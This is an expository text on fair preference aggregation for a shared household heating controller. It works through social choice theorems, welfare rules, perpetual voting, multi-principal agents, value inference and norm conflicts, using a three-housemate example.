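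Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. He showed that if a method turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, it can meet two further conditions only by copying one person's ranking every time. The first condition is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too. The second is that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. In Ana's home, copying one person's ranking would put the account holder back in charge.

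The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved a companion result in the 1970s. If there are at least three options, each can win, and people may rank them in any order, then only a dictatorial rule is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the household decides how to use its budget by voting on evenings against mornings, then on the winner against the window. If all three people vote honestly, evenings beat mornings but lose to the window, Ana's last choice. If Ana instead votes for mornings in the first round, mornings win both votes and she gets her second choice.

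*Mechanism Design without Money* (Fotakis) lists several ways around these theorems, including randomisation, payments, voting systems that are computationally hard to manipulate, and limits on the preferences the rule has to handle. The controller could draw a name each evening and follow that person's request. Nobody would gain by lying, but one evening in three the room would be at 16 °C, which is hard on Ana. Using a single dial is an example of limiting the preferences, and this approach can sometimes handle more than one setting. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) covers decisions with several dimensions, provided that what a person wants on one does not depend on the others. The three could then take one median for the temperature and another for the hour when the heating goes off. Cleo may not meet that condition,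 since someone worried about the bill might accept 21 °C for two hours but not for eight.

### Comparing benefits

Distances in degrees don't measure how much each person gains. Suppose the household could score how good each option is for each person, counting comfort, health and their share of the bill.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 °C | 10 | 8 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 80 |
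| 20 °C | 6 | 8 | 4 | 18 | 4 | 192 |
| Heating off | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 27 |

The utilitarian rule selects 22 °C, which has the largest total benefit. Maximin selects 20 °C, where the worst-off person gets 4, more than the worst-off person gets at any other temperature considered. The Nash product, which the mathematician John Nash used to describe fair bargains, multiplies the benefits and also selects 20 °C. Multiplication penalises options that leave someone with very little.

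If the agent followed a rule based only on equality, it would turn the heating off. Everyone would then be equal at 3, but all three would be better off at 20 °C. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and it is the main reason few people defend equality as the only goal. Someone who values equality among other things can still count the gap between Ana's 10 and Cleo's 1 against 22 °C.

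Now suppose that Cleo's numbers were on a different scale and should all be ten times larger.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 °C | 10 | 8 | 10 | 28 | 8 | 800 |
| 20 °C | 6 | 8 | 40 | 54 | 6 | 1,920 |
| Heating off | 3 | 3 | 30 | 36 | 3 | 270 |

Cleo ranks the options as before, and the ratios between Cleo's benefits are the same. But the utilitarian rule now chooses 20 °C and maximin chooses 22 °C, the reverse of their original choices. The Nash product still chooses 20 °C, because multiplying one person's numbers by ten multiplies every product by ten. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes the Nash solution as sometimes more utilitarian and sometimes more egalitarian. In this household, it agrees with maximin on the original numbers and with the utilitarian rule on the new ones.

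The utilitarian rule and maximin both depend on whether a point for Cleo is worth as much as a point for Ana. Economists call this interpersonal comparison, and Cleo's choices alone can't settle it. The controller could ask what each person would pay for a warmer room, but Cleo has little money and would offer little even if the warmth mattered a great deal to her. It could instead rescale each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. In the original table, this raises the utilitarian total for 20 °C to 2.43, against 2 for 22 °C, and changes the answer from 22 °C to 20 °C. Rescaling also gives the difference between Ben's best and worst evenings the same weight as the difference between Ana's, though Ana's affects her health.

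The Nash product doesn't depend on the scale of each person's scores, but it does depend on where zero is set. If we add 10 to all of Cleo's original scores, the product becomes 880 at 22 °C and 672 at 20 °C, so the Nash choice switches to 22 °C. Bargaining theorists usually set zero at what each person would get if negotiations failed. If that means no heating, each person's gains are measured from a score of 3. Cleo would lose two points at 22 °C and refuse, which leaves 20 °C. But if Ben holds the only login, the household might instead carry on with his schedule, and changing the fallback would give some people a stronger bargaining position.

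### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known mathematical argument for adding up people's preferences in 1955. He assumed that each member's preferences between gambles, and the group's, follow expected utility, which values a gamble at the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's value for an option must then be a weighted sum of its members' values for it, plus a constant.

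A case with only Ana and Cleo shows the appeal of the utilitarian rule. Full heating gives Ana 10 and Cleo 0, no heating gives the reverse, and a lukewarm room gives each of them 4. If they toss a coin between full heating and none, each can expect 5, so both prefer the toss to the lukewarm room. The utilitarian rule also favors the toss. A maximin rule applied to final results rejects it because one of them is certain to end up with 0, and so overrules a preference they both share.

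Maximin could be applied to expected benefits instead, which would make the coin toss acceptable. But the toss would then rank above both full heating and no heating, even though it must result in one of them. This violates expected utility theory, in which a gamble can't be better than its best possible outcome. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that a group may reasonably have this preference, because a coin toss gives both people a fair chance, while choosing full heating outright gives Cleo none. Whether Harsanyi's argument succeeds depends partly on whether a fair procedure has value apart from its results.

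Another dispute concerns what the numbers measure. *Measure of Morality* (2025) reports that the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark deny that Harsanyi's result is utilitarian, while the philosophers John Broome and David McCarthy argue that it is. A number inferred from someone's choices between gambles may reflect their caution as well as how well off they would be. Under the theorem, the household should add the numbers, but it must decide the weights separately, such as whether Cleo's number should count once or ten times.

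### Rawls and the worst-off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He argued that they would accept social and economic inequalities only if these worked to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. They couldn't estimate their chances of being poor, they would care relatively little about gains above a decent minimum, and some possible outcomes would be intolerable, so it would make sense for them to choose the principles whose worst outcome was least bad.

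The household could write its heating rule before anyone knew who would fall ill or lose a job. Each person might end up in Ana's position or Cleo's, so each would want protection from both the cold and the bill.

Harsanyi replied that people in that position should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose whatever gives the highest average. Woodgate and Ajmeri cite an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein of how caution can go too far. One bet has a 70% chance of winning £100 and a 30% chance of losing £30, and another has equal chances of winning or losing £10. Under maximin, the second bet is better because its worst result is a smaller loss, even though the first is worth £61 on average and the second nothing. They add that maximin is more appealing when the worst outcome could be catastrophic. A cough that turns into pneumonia might count as catastrophic for Ana, but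 an evening in a jumper wouldn't for Ben.

Maximin can also require a large loss for one person to give another a tiny gain. If the only way to raise Cleo from 4 to 4.1 were to lower Ana from 10 to 4.1, maximin would require it. The utilitarian rule has the opposite fault of letting many small benefits outweigh a disaster for one person. If a hundred people shared the thermostat, a slight saving for each of the other 99 could justify leaving Ana seriously ill.

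*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) examines these two faults, which economists call the tyrannies of non-aggregation and aggregation. It proves that some natural ways of ruling out both are incompatible, but that a compromise is possible if the ranking of options may change when we copy the whole population several times over. In the version it proposes, the decision-maker chooses a poverty threshold and how strongly to protect people from being outweighed by others' gains. A heating controller could similarly add up benefits in the ordinary way while everyone is safe, and give priority to anyone whose health or finances fall below a line that the household would still have to agree on.

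Rawls intended maximin for the basic institutions of a society, such as its constitution and main economic arrangements. In 1974 he explicitly excluded small-scale cases, such as how a doctor should treat patients. He also compared people by their income, opportunities and similar resources, not by how satisfied they felt. A designer therefore can't justify using maximin in a home by citing Rawls, though there may be other good reasons to use it.

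### Other principles

Total benefit and the position of the worst-off are two of many possible standards. Woodgate and Ajmeri catalogued 21 ethical principles in their 2024 survey of research on AI and computer science, arranging them in a tree with branches for duties and rules, good character, and consequences. They found that researchers discuss some principles, such as utilitarianism, far more than others, such as doing no harm.

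One version of egalitarianism aims to remove inequalities that come from bad luck but not those that come from choice. In Ana's household, it would favour Ana, who didn't choose to have a bad chest, over Ben, who chooses to wear a T-shirt. Cleo's case is harder, because Cleo may be short of money through misfortune, a decision to work less, or both. Woodgate and Ajmeri note that it is often hard to tell what a person can control.

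Proportionalism gives people rights according to what they contribute. As long as the three split the bill equally, they have an equal say. But if Ana and Ben agreed to pay part of Cleo's share, Cleo would have less say over the temperature, which would probably make their help less kind.

Other principles do little to help choose a temperature. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share. When three people sit in the same room and pay the same amount, their shares are identical, so every setpoint from 10 to 30 °C is envy-free. A strict rule against causing harm might forbid 16 °C because of Ana's chest and 22 °C because of Cleo's debts. As Woodgate and Ajmeri point out, such a rule isn't enough to decide what to do when every option harms someone.

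The catalogue is therefore more useful as a list of considerations than as a set of options for a manufacturer to choose from. Testing several principles on the same figures at least shows whether the choice of principle matters. With the original benefits, 20 °C is best under both maximin and the Nash product, and its utilitarian total is only one point lower than that of 22 °C. If the household doubts its numbers, 20 °C is a sensible choice. Simulations can extend such comparisons to many more situations.

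### Avoiding a single choice

All these rules assume that everyone must have the same temperature. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) questions a similar assumption in the work of Lera-Leri and colleagues, because a single consensus may represent nobody when people fall into distinct groups, and some people may not want to join it. In the paper's method, each person states a position and how far they are willing to move from it. The method assumes that people resist change most on the values they care about most. Software agents exchange positions with others whose positions are close enough, and gradually form groups, each with its own agreement. Using the same Dutch and European surveys, the paper reports substantially higher individual utilities than under existing methods.

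Grouping should bring some improvement, since people in smaller and more similar groups have to compromise less. The harder part at home is giving each group a different temperature. If Ana and Ben are each willing to move by one degree and Cleo by none, the method would put Ana and Ben together at about 22 °C and leave Cleo at 16 °C, which is useful only if Cleo can be in a different room from them.

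With separate heating zones, a valve on each radiator could keep Ana's bedroom at 23 °C and Cleo's at 16 °C, and the three would need a common rule only for the living room. But heat leaks through walls, and if they still split the bill equally, Cleo pays a third of the cost of heating Ana's bedroom. Zones can also stop the household from spending evenings together. The controller would meet both requests if Cleo kept the living room cold and Ana spent every evening in her warm bedroom.

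Personal heaters let people stay in the same room. If electricity costs €0.30 per kilowatt-hour, a heated blanket that draws 100 watts for five hours a night would cost €4.50 a month, compared with €24 for raising the room from 21 to 23 °C at €12 a degree. Larger heaters bring back the free-rider dilemma unless each person pays for their own. Ana would also still breathe the cooler air, so a blanket may keep her warm without helping her chest.

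Payments can settle a disagreement without dividing the room. Suppose that, after everyone has paid a third of the extra gas bill, going from 20 to 22 °C is worth €15 a month to Ana and nothing to Ben, and is as bad for Cleo as losing €9 a month. If Ana pays Cleo €12 a month, Ana and Cleo are each €3 better off than at 20 °C. But this gives Cleo a reason to overstate the loss, perhaps as €14, and Ana a reason to understate the value of the warmth, perhaps as €10.

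A Groves mechanism, which Larson covers in *Mechanism Design*, removes the reason to lie. In its best-known form, anyone whose report changes the decision pays an amount equal to the others' resulting loss. Ana's report changes the decision from 20 to 22 °C, so Ana pays €9. Claiming a higher value wouldn't lower that payment. If Cleo exaggerated enough to keep the room at 20 °C, Cleo would have to pay €15 to avoid a loss of €9. Ana's €9 can't go to Cleo, because Cleo would then gain by overstating the loss. The money has to leave the household, perhaps as a gift to charity, which people trying to save on heating might find absurd.

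The mechanism also assumes that each extra euro matters equally to a person however much they have already paid, which isn't true of someone as short of money as Cleo. It also charges Ana for needing a warmer room because of her bad chest. The housemates may do better with an informal deal in which Ana and Ben each cover some of Cleo's share of the bill in return for a warmer room, even though nobody could prove that everyone had been honest about what the extra warmth was worth to them.

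## Serving several people over time and learning what they want

A controller that sets the heating every evening can put one person's wishes first today and another's tomorrow, which a single decision doesn't allow. It also has more to learn, because residents' wishes change and few residents will fill in a form every night.

### Taking turns

Suppose Ben is away for a fortnight, and Ana still wants 23 °C and Cleo 16 °C. The controller could alternate between the two temperatures or hold 19.5 °C every evening. Which plan is better depends on how discomfort grows as the room gets further from the temperature a person wants.

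| Discomfort at d degrees from the ideal | Alternating, average per person | 19.5 °C every evening |
|---|---|---|
| d | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| d squared | 24.5 | 12.25 |
| d, but never more than 4 | 2 | 3.5 |

Alternating gives each of them one perfect evening and then one that is seven degrees off, while a steady compromise is 3.5 degrees off every evening. If discomfort is proportional to distance, the two plans are equally good. If it grows with the square of distance, the compromise causes half as much discomfort over two evenings, 24.5 compared with 49. Alternating is better when discomfort levels off at larger distances. For example, once Ana has given up on the living room and gone to bed, a few more degrees of cold there make no difference to her.

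These sums leave out any effect of one evening on the next. If one evening at 16 °C starts a cough that lasts for days, Ana doesn't get the full benefit of the warm evening that follows, and alternating is worse than it appears in the table.

When Ben returns, taking equal turns no longer serves everyone equally well. If the controller rotates through 23, 21 and 16 °C, the room is on average 3 degrees from what Ana wants, 2.3 from what Ben wants and 4 from what Cleo wants. Ana and Ben have similar tastes, so on each other's evenings the temperature is still fairly close to what they want.

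In *FAIRO*, Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki (2023) faced the same problem in a simulated house. Three simulated people in separate rooms shared one setpoint, and their preferred temperatures ranged from 62 °F (17 °C) when asleep to 77 °F (25 °C) when relaxing. For each person, the software counted how often the setpoint was within 2.5 degrees of what they wanted and how often it wasn't. It learned how much weight to give each person's request so that these counts stayed similar across the three people.

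Over about two simulated months, this made satisfaction much more equal than strict rotation did, with everyone scoring about 0.64 out of 1. But rotation gave higher scores overall, and it was also the most equal method when Zhao and colleagues compared predicted bodily comfort instead of the tallies. Their fairness measure gives a perfect score when three people are never satisfied, because their records are identical. The software avoids that result only because half of its reward depends on comfort.

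### Keeping a record of who gave way

Judging whether the controller is fair requires knowing its past decisions as well as tonight's temperature. If the room is at 16 °C tonight, Cleo may have got her way for the first time in a week or the fifth. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) defines fairness over the history of decisions. It gives each person a running score for how well the decisions so far have served them, and calls the history unfair to anyone whose score is below the average.

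The timing of score checks also matters. Two weeks at 23 °C followed by two weeks at 16 °C leave Ana and Cleo with equal scores at the end of the month, but Cleo would be behind at three of the four weekly checks. Someone currently struggling with a bill or a bad chest has good reason to prefer weekly checks.

The record can be as small as one running total per person. Alamdari and colleagues simulated a shop that hands out one doughnut at a time to five customers, who aren't always at the counter. A learning agent that stored each customer's total, and also trained on totals it had not reached, shared the doughnuts more fairly than agents that had to learn what to remember. The researchers used a hand-written rule for taking turns as their benchmark for the best possible result. A rule like that is probably enough for a heating controller with three housemates and one dial.

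One candidate comes from the study of repeated votes. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) warns that people who always lose may stop taking part. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes a remedy that Lackner suggested in 2020. Each person's vote has a weight of 1/(1 + s), where s is the number of times that person has already been satisfied. Suppose Ana and Ben always vote for a warm evening, Cleo always votes for a cool one, and a tie goes to whoever lost last.

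| Evening | Weight for warm | Weight for cool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | Warm |
| 2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1 | Cool |
| 3 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 | Warm |
| 4 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 1/2 | Warm |
| 5 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 1/2 | Cool |

If this continues, Cleo gets one evening in three, in line with her share of the votes. Equalising satisfaction, as Zhao and colleagues try to do, would give her every second evening. Ana and Ben could reasonably object that the two of them together would then get no more evenings than Cleo alone. Cleo could reply that she is outnumbered whenever the other two happen to agree. The household has to decide which split is fair before the controller can track whether each person is getting their share.

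Researchers also ask how many times in a row a rule can disappoint the same person, which they call a dry spell, and whether easy decisions distort hard ones, as they can in this household. If the second evening is so mild that all three want the heating off, everyone's count goes up by one. The next evening the weights are 2/3 for warm and 1/2 for cool, so Cleo loses her turn even though nobody gave anything up on the mild evening. The controller can avoid this by leaving unanimous evenings out of the record. Absences also need a rule, and *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes software delegates for people who miss some of the votes.

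A record also gives people a new reason to exaggerate. If sacrifice is recorded in degrees and Cleo claims to want 10 °C, she appears to give up eleven degrees at 21 °C, when she really gives up five. Even with the median, where nobody gains by lying on a single evening, people can benefit from lying once tonight's answer affects tomorrow's weight.

### When people expect different things

So far the weights have moved towards whoever has been losing. Critch and Russell (2017) showed in *Servant of Many Masters* that there can be a reason to move them instead towards whoever's beliefs have proved right.

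They looked for plans that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan would be better for one principal without being worse for another. Each principal judges the plans in advance, by their own beliefs. If the principals share the same beliefs, such a plan gives each of them a fixed weight, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If their beliefs differ, each person's weight has to change in proportion to

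starting weight × the probability that person gave to what has since happened.

Suppose Ana thinks the market price of gas has an 80% chance of spiking tomorrow, and Cleo thinks the chance is 20%. Their own tariff is fixed until spring, so a spike wouldn't change their bill. They start with equal weights of 0.5. After a spike, Ana's weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Cleo's is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. If the price doesn't spike, the ratio is 1 to 4. If both had said 80%, the ratio would have stayed at 1 to 1 either way.

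Ana and Cleo would both choose to let a forecast about gas prices affect whose comfort counts. Suppose an evening at 23 °C is worth 30 to Ana and nothing to Cleo, an evening at 16 °C is the reverse, and 19.5 °C is worth 20 to each. The controller offers them 23 °C if the price spikes and 16 °C if it doesn't. Ana is 80% sure the price will spike, so she expects 80% of 30, which is 24. Cleo is 80% sure it won't, and also expects 24. Both prefer this offer to 19.5 °C, which would give each of them a certain 20.

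The scores come from Critch and Russell's example, in which Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. Each expects a score of 27 if the whole cake goes to whoever guessed right, and 20 if they get half each. Critch and Russell prove that if the agent uses fixed weights, at least one of the two expects less than 27, whatever the weights are.

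A small disagreement may not change the temperature. If Ana had said 60% and Cleo 40%, the weights after a spike would be 0.6 and 0.4. An evening at 23 °C would then score 0.6 × 30 = 18, below the 20 for the compromise, so the room would stay at 19.5 °C.

### After the bet is settled

The difficulty comes the next day, when the price has spiked, the room is at 23 °C, and Cleo is getting nothing from a deal she expected to win. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the advantage depends on people staying willing to honour the agreement once its bets are settled. They also leave the case where principals keep some control over the agent after setting it up for later work, and Cleo has such control because she can reach the dial.

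In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind and looked at how its decisions would appear to the principal who lost out. The agent moved around a grid with two goals. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ground was slippery, so one move in five would fail.

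On firm ground, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. The second principal would have given such a run a probability of only about 17%. Until the turn, the second principal would have predicted a good result, but the prediction then fell sharply. Desai and colleagues note that someone in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. On slippery ground, the first move failed. The first principal had considered failure impossible, so that principal's weight dropped to zero at once and could never recover.

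Weights can also become extremely unequal without anyone claiming certainty. If the price spiked five days in a row and Ana and Cleo each repeated her odds every day, Ana would end up with 1,024 times Cleo's weight. This would be an unreasonable way to set the heating, because Cleo would lose her say for misjudging the gas market even though Ana's need for warmth hadn't changed.

There is also a case against making the bet at all. Whatever the price does, either Ana or Cleo gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while the compromise reliably gives them 40 between them. They agree to the bet only because each thinks the other is mistaken, and they can't both be right. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" and argued that it deserves less respect than agreement based on shared beliefs.

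The theorem is correct, and it probably suits companies that draw up a contract with lawyers and can absorb a loss. Housemates would do better to compare their reasons for expecting a spike. Critch and Russell assume the principals have already done this and still disagree. If talking brings the housemates' forecasts together, the weights don't change. If they still disagree, the household could cap how far any weight can move. This would give up some of the expected gain but leave Cleo with a reason to keep to the agreement.

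### Learning from what people do

To use any of these methods, an agent needs to know what each person wants, which it could learn by watching them. In an assistance game, an agent acts for a person but is at first unsure what that person wants, so it has to learn while it helps. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea to an agent that acts for several people whose wishes may differ widely.

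The extension to several people changes their incentives. A person who has an agent to themselves gains by showing it what they like. When an agent serves a group, it tries to do well by the whole group, so each member may gain by exaggerating their likes or dislikes.

Suppose each housemate controls the heating for one week, and the controller then holds the average of their choices for the rest of the winter. If all three choose the temperature they like, the choices are 23, 21 and 16 °C, and the controller holds 20 °C. If Cleo sets 10 °C instead of 16 °C during her week, it holds 18 °C. She spends seven evenings six degrees below what she likes, a total of 42 degree-evenings, and Ana has to spend that week at 10 °C too. Every evening after that is two degrees closer to Cleo's ideal than it would have been. If discomfort is proportional to distance from the ideal, she makes up for the cold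 week in three weeks and benefits from then on.

Someone who gives a false demonstration has to live with it while it lasts, unlike someone who gives a false answer on a form. If the controller held its average for only two weeks before learning again, Cleo would lose 42 by faking and gain only 28, so she would do better to behave naturally. But the residents would then run the heating themselves for three weeks out of every five, so the agent would be of little use.

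Fickinger and colleagues prove general versions of both halves of this. When demonstrations matter little compared with what the agent does afterwards, Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result about dishonest voting applies to demonstrations too. In a second paper, also from 2020, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, show that any rule becomes safe once the demonstrations matter enough. A sufficient condition is

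β > M/γ,

where β is how much a person cares about the demonstration itself relative to the agent's later action, M is the highest score any option can have, and γ is the smallest gap between someone's favourite option and their next best. If the top score is 10 and the gap is 1, the demonstration has to matter more than ten times as much as what follows.

This guarantee is of little use for a thermostat. A room half a degree from the ideal is almost as good as the ideal, so γ is tiny and the bound is very large. A whole winter also matters more than one week. The result fits better where people choose among a few very different options, and demonstrations that fall short of the bound can still reduce the scope for manipulation. With three voters, three options and a plurality vote, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the share of possible preferences open to manipulation falls from a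 third when demonstrations have no consequences to a ninth when they matter as much as the outcome.

Fickinger and colleagues give the real example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks. They suggest that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where the pranksters would have had something to lose.

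Even when people act honestly, their choices may reveal too little about what they want. Suppose 23, 19.5 and 16 °C are worth 6, 4 and 0 to Ana, and 0, 4 and 6 to Cleo. The best joint choice is 19.5 °C, with a total of 8 against 6 for either extreme, but neither of them would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues propose an agent that lets people choose in turn and carries out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before. Cleo would get 16 °C once, and would then have to show what she likes next best. The agent learns the order of her preferences but not their strength, so the worst-case loss still grows with the number of options.

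### Who touched the dial and who was cold

In these models the agent knows who is demonstrating, and everyone gets a turn. A real thermostat log records, at best, whose phone or hand changed the setting. If Ana asks Ben to turn the heating up, the log shows a request from Ben. If she puts up with the cold, the log shows nothing, and an agent using it to track who has given way would treat her as owed nothing.

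People who are at home more leave more data. Suppose that in one week Ben sets 21 °C six times, Ana sets 23 °C twice and Cleo sets 16 °C once. An agent that pools the adjustments gets an average of 20.9 °C, close to Ben's choice. If it first averages each person's settings and then averages the three people, it gets 20 °C. This correction is easy, but it works only if the log correctly records who made each adjustment.

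An agent that learns only temperatures will also make mistakes when circumstances change. If the price of gas halved, Cleo might want 19 °C, and an agent that had learned only that she likes 16 °C would keep her cold needlessly. To predict the change, it would need to have learned that she chose 16 °C to save money.

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, 2023) divide the task of learning people's values into identifying which values matter in a given setting, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining the rankings. They doubt that questionnaires or observation alone are enough. People give incomplete and hypothetical answers when asked about their values in general, and the values behind an action are often unclear even to the person who acted. They therefore recommend using people's actions together with the reasons they give, and asking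 about particular choices.

For example, after Cleo turns the heating down, the controller could ask whether the room was too warm or the heating was too expensive. She could answer that more easily than a question about how she ranks comfort and thrift, and her answer would distinguish two explanations that look the same in the log. The controller could ask only when the two explanations call for different settings, as they would when the price of gas changes.

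Liscio (2025), in *Value preferences estimation and disambiguation in hybrid participatory systems*, observes that people's choices and stated motivations don't always agree, and proposes agents that talk to participants to clear up the difference. If Cleo says that health matters most to her but keeps choosing 16 °C, she may be unable to afford a warmer home. If so, an agent that relied only on her choices would wrongly conclude that she cares little about her health.

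Liscio and colleagues also want people to be able to dispute what the software infers about their values. In their example, a citizen named Amber takes part in an online discussion of COVID-19 rules, and her estimated values differ from those of the group. The software may have worked from an incomplete list of values or misread her behaviour, or she may hold a minority view. Her agent asks follow-up questions to find out which. In the heating case, the list might contain comfort, health and thrift but omit hospitality, so the software would interpret Ben's habit of warming the room for guests as a preference for heat.

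These are proposals for research, and the 2023 paper doesn't test them on a household. It also warns that people may mislead their agents, especially under egalitarian rules such as the midpoint. Asking for reasons makes this harder to detect, since the controller can check that the room was at 16 °C but not that Cleo was worried about the bill. Ana may also understate her discomfort if Ben and Cleo can see her answers, so the controller should at least question each of them privately.

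## When values conflict with norms, or norms with each other

Complete information about what Ana, Ben and Cleo want may not be enough for a controller to determine what it is allowed to do, because the three have also made agreements with each other. In October, Ben and Cleo promised to keep Ana's room at 21 °C or more whenever she is ill. In November, all three raised the night-time limit from 18 to 19 °C to make late evenings more comfortable. One night in December, Ana has bronchitis, and the controller has to choose a setpoint at 22:00.

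### Who owes what to whom

Singh, in *Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, writes every type of norm in the same form:

Norm(subject, object, context, antecedent, consequent).

In a commitment or a prohibition, the subject is whoever the norm binds and the object is whoever they owe it to. The context is the organisation in which the norm holds, here the household. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is what the subject must then bring about or avoid. The household's two agreements look like this:

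- **The night limit.** Prohibition(each housemate, the other two, the household, it is after 22:00, the home is above 19 °C)
- **The promise.** Commitment(Ben and Cleo, Ana, the household, Ana is ill, Ana's room is at 21 °C or more)

Writing out who owes each norm to whom shows whom the controller could ask for an exception. Ben and Cleo made their promise to Ana, so she can release them from it for a night. She can't lift the night limit alone, because each housemate owes it to the other two.

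Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, say that two obligations φ and ψ conflict when

O φ ∧ O ψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ),

which means that φ is obligatory, ψ is obligatory, and they are not possible together. Tonight φ is "the home is at 19 °C or less" and ψ is "Ana's room is at 21 °C or more". The home has a single heating zone, so Ana's room is as warm as all the others and no setpoint satisfies both. A separate valve on her radiator would remove the conflict without any change to the agreements. Splitting the difference doesn't help, since 20 °C breaks both.

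Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that in standard logics of obligation, a single conflict implies that everything is obligatory. A heating controller using such a logic would conclude from one conflict that it must open all the windows. The controller needs a way to stop a contradiction from affecting its other conclusions, and a way to choose between the conflicting requirements.

### Norms as limits

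In Sileno and Zurek's proposed architecture, norms set the limits within which an agent maximises values. This works well on an ordinary night. The three users would like 23, 21 and 16 °C. A controller that minimises the total distance from their requests would choose the median, 21 °C, but the night limit rules that out, so it chooses the highest temperature allowed, 19 °C.

Legal minimum temperatures can be limits of the same kind. New York City's Housing Maintenance Code, for example, requires owners to heat rented homes from October to May. Between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., rooms must be at least 68 °F (20 °C) if it is below 55 °F (13 °C) outside. At night they must be at least 62 °F (about 17 °C), whatever the weather. If Ana's home were in New York and the landlord ran the heating, the controller could choose only between about 17 and 19 °C on an ordinary night, even if everyone voted for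 16 °C.

In Singh's terms, the landlord is the subject of that law and the tenants are its object. It obliges the landlord to supply heat but doesn't oblige Cleo to use it, so a controller that tenants run for themselves could legally set a lower temperature. The World Health Organization recommends 18 °C as a safe minimum for most people in cold seasons and says that people with chronic illnesses may need more. This advice isn't binding, but the household could adopt 18 °C as its lower limit. The controller would then be limited to between 18 and 19 °C after ten.

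An absolute limit can also rule out the setpoint that would be best for Ana, so Sileno and Zurek say that someone has to keep checking whether the norms still serve the values behind them. Other researchers have built agents that may break a norm themselves, such as Elessar in simulation.

When Ana is ill, the two agreements leave no acceptable setpoint. The architecture handles such conflicts in a separate step, which takes the conflicting norms, the values at stake and the current situation, and returns extra rules about which norm overrides which. As one option, Sileno and Zurek mention overriding a norm only when doing so prevents enough harm. For example, the household might decide to override the night limit if Ana has a fever above 38 °C. Values therefore help decide which limit to drop, as well as what to do within the remaining limits. But the architecture is a sketch that shows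 where to choose between the two agreements and leaves others to work out how.

### Priority rules from the law

Lawyers have dealt with conflicting rules for centuries. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) lists three common grounds for ranking norms: which authority issued them, when they were issued, and how specific they are.

| Priority goes to | The household's case | Setpoint |
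|---|---|---|
| The higher authority | The housemates made both agreements as equals | No answer |
| The later norm | The limit dates from November, the promise from October | 19 °C |
| The more specific norm | The promise covers only nights when Ana is ill | 21 °C |

Ranking by authority works when a law conflicts with a house rule. It does little to resolve conflicts between equals, unless the controller treats the account holder, Ben, as the higher authority, in which case he decides.

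Ranking by date would now make the controller leave Ana colder when she is ill, because the housemates changed the limit after making the promise. Nobody intended this, since they changed the limit in November to make the home warmer. A date shows which text is newer, but not whether the people who wrote it meant to cancel the older one. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) observes that people regularly add exceptions to their earlier instructions as well as overriding them. Its method uses the whole series of instructions to work out what a person currently considers permissible, and the agent checks this before acting on a plan.

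Ranking by specificity seems to fit best, since most people would read the promise as an exception to the limit. Strictly, though, neither agreement is a special case of the other, because Ana can be ill at noon, when the limit doesn't apply, and healthy after ten, when it does. A promise of "21 °C after ten when Ana is ill" would clearly be the narrower rule, and the housemates could settle the matter in advance by wording it that way.

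The last two rows of the table also contradict each other. Lawyers often hold that a later general rule doesn't displace an earlier special one, which would give 21 °C. The controller would need to have this additional priority rule before the conflict arose.

### Choosing the norm that fits a person's values

In *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (2018), Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues tried to predict which of two conflicting norms a person would want to keep. They worked with an app through which parents and children agree when to share their locations. In one example, a father, Paul, wants his eight-year-old, Mary, to share her location when she gets to the park. He also wants her not to share it between three and five, while he is in a meeting. If Mary reaches the park at four, the app can't follow both norms.

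To build a value profile, a person divides a pie chart among five values (friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility) according to how much each matters to them in general. They then divide a chart for each agreement according to how far it serves each value. The method compares the profiles value by value and predicts that the person will prefer the agreement whose profile is closer to their own.

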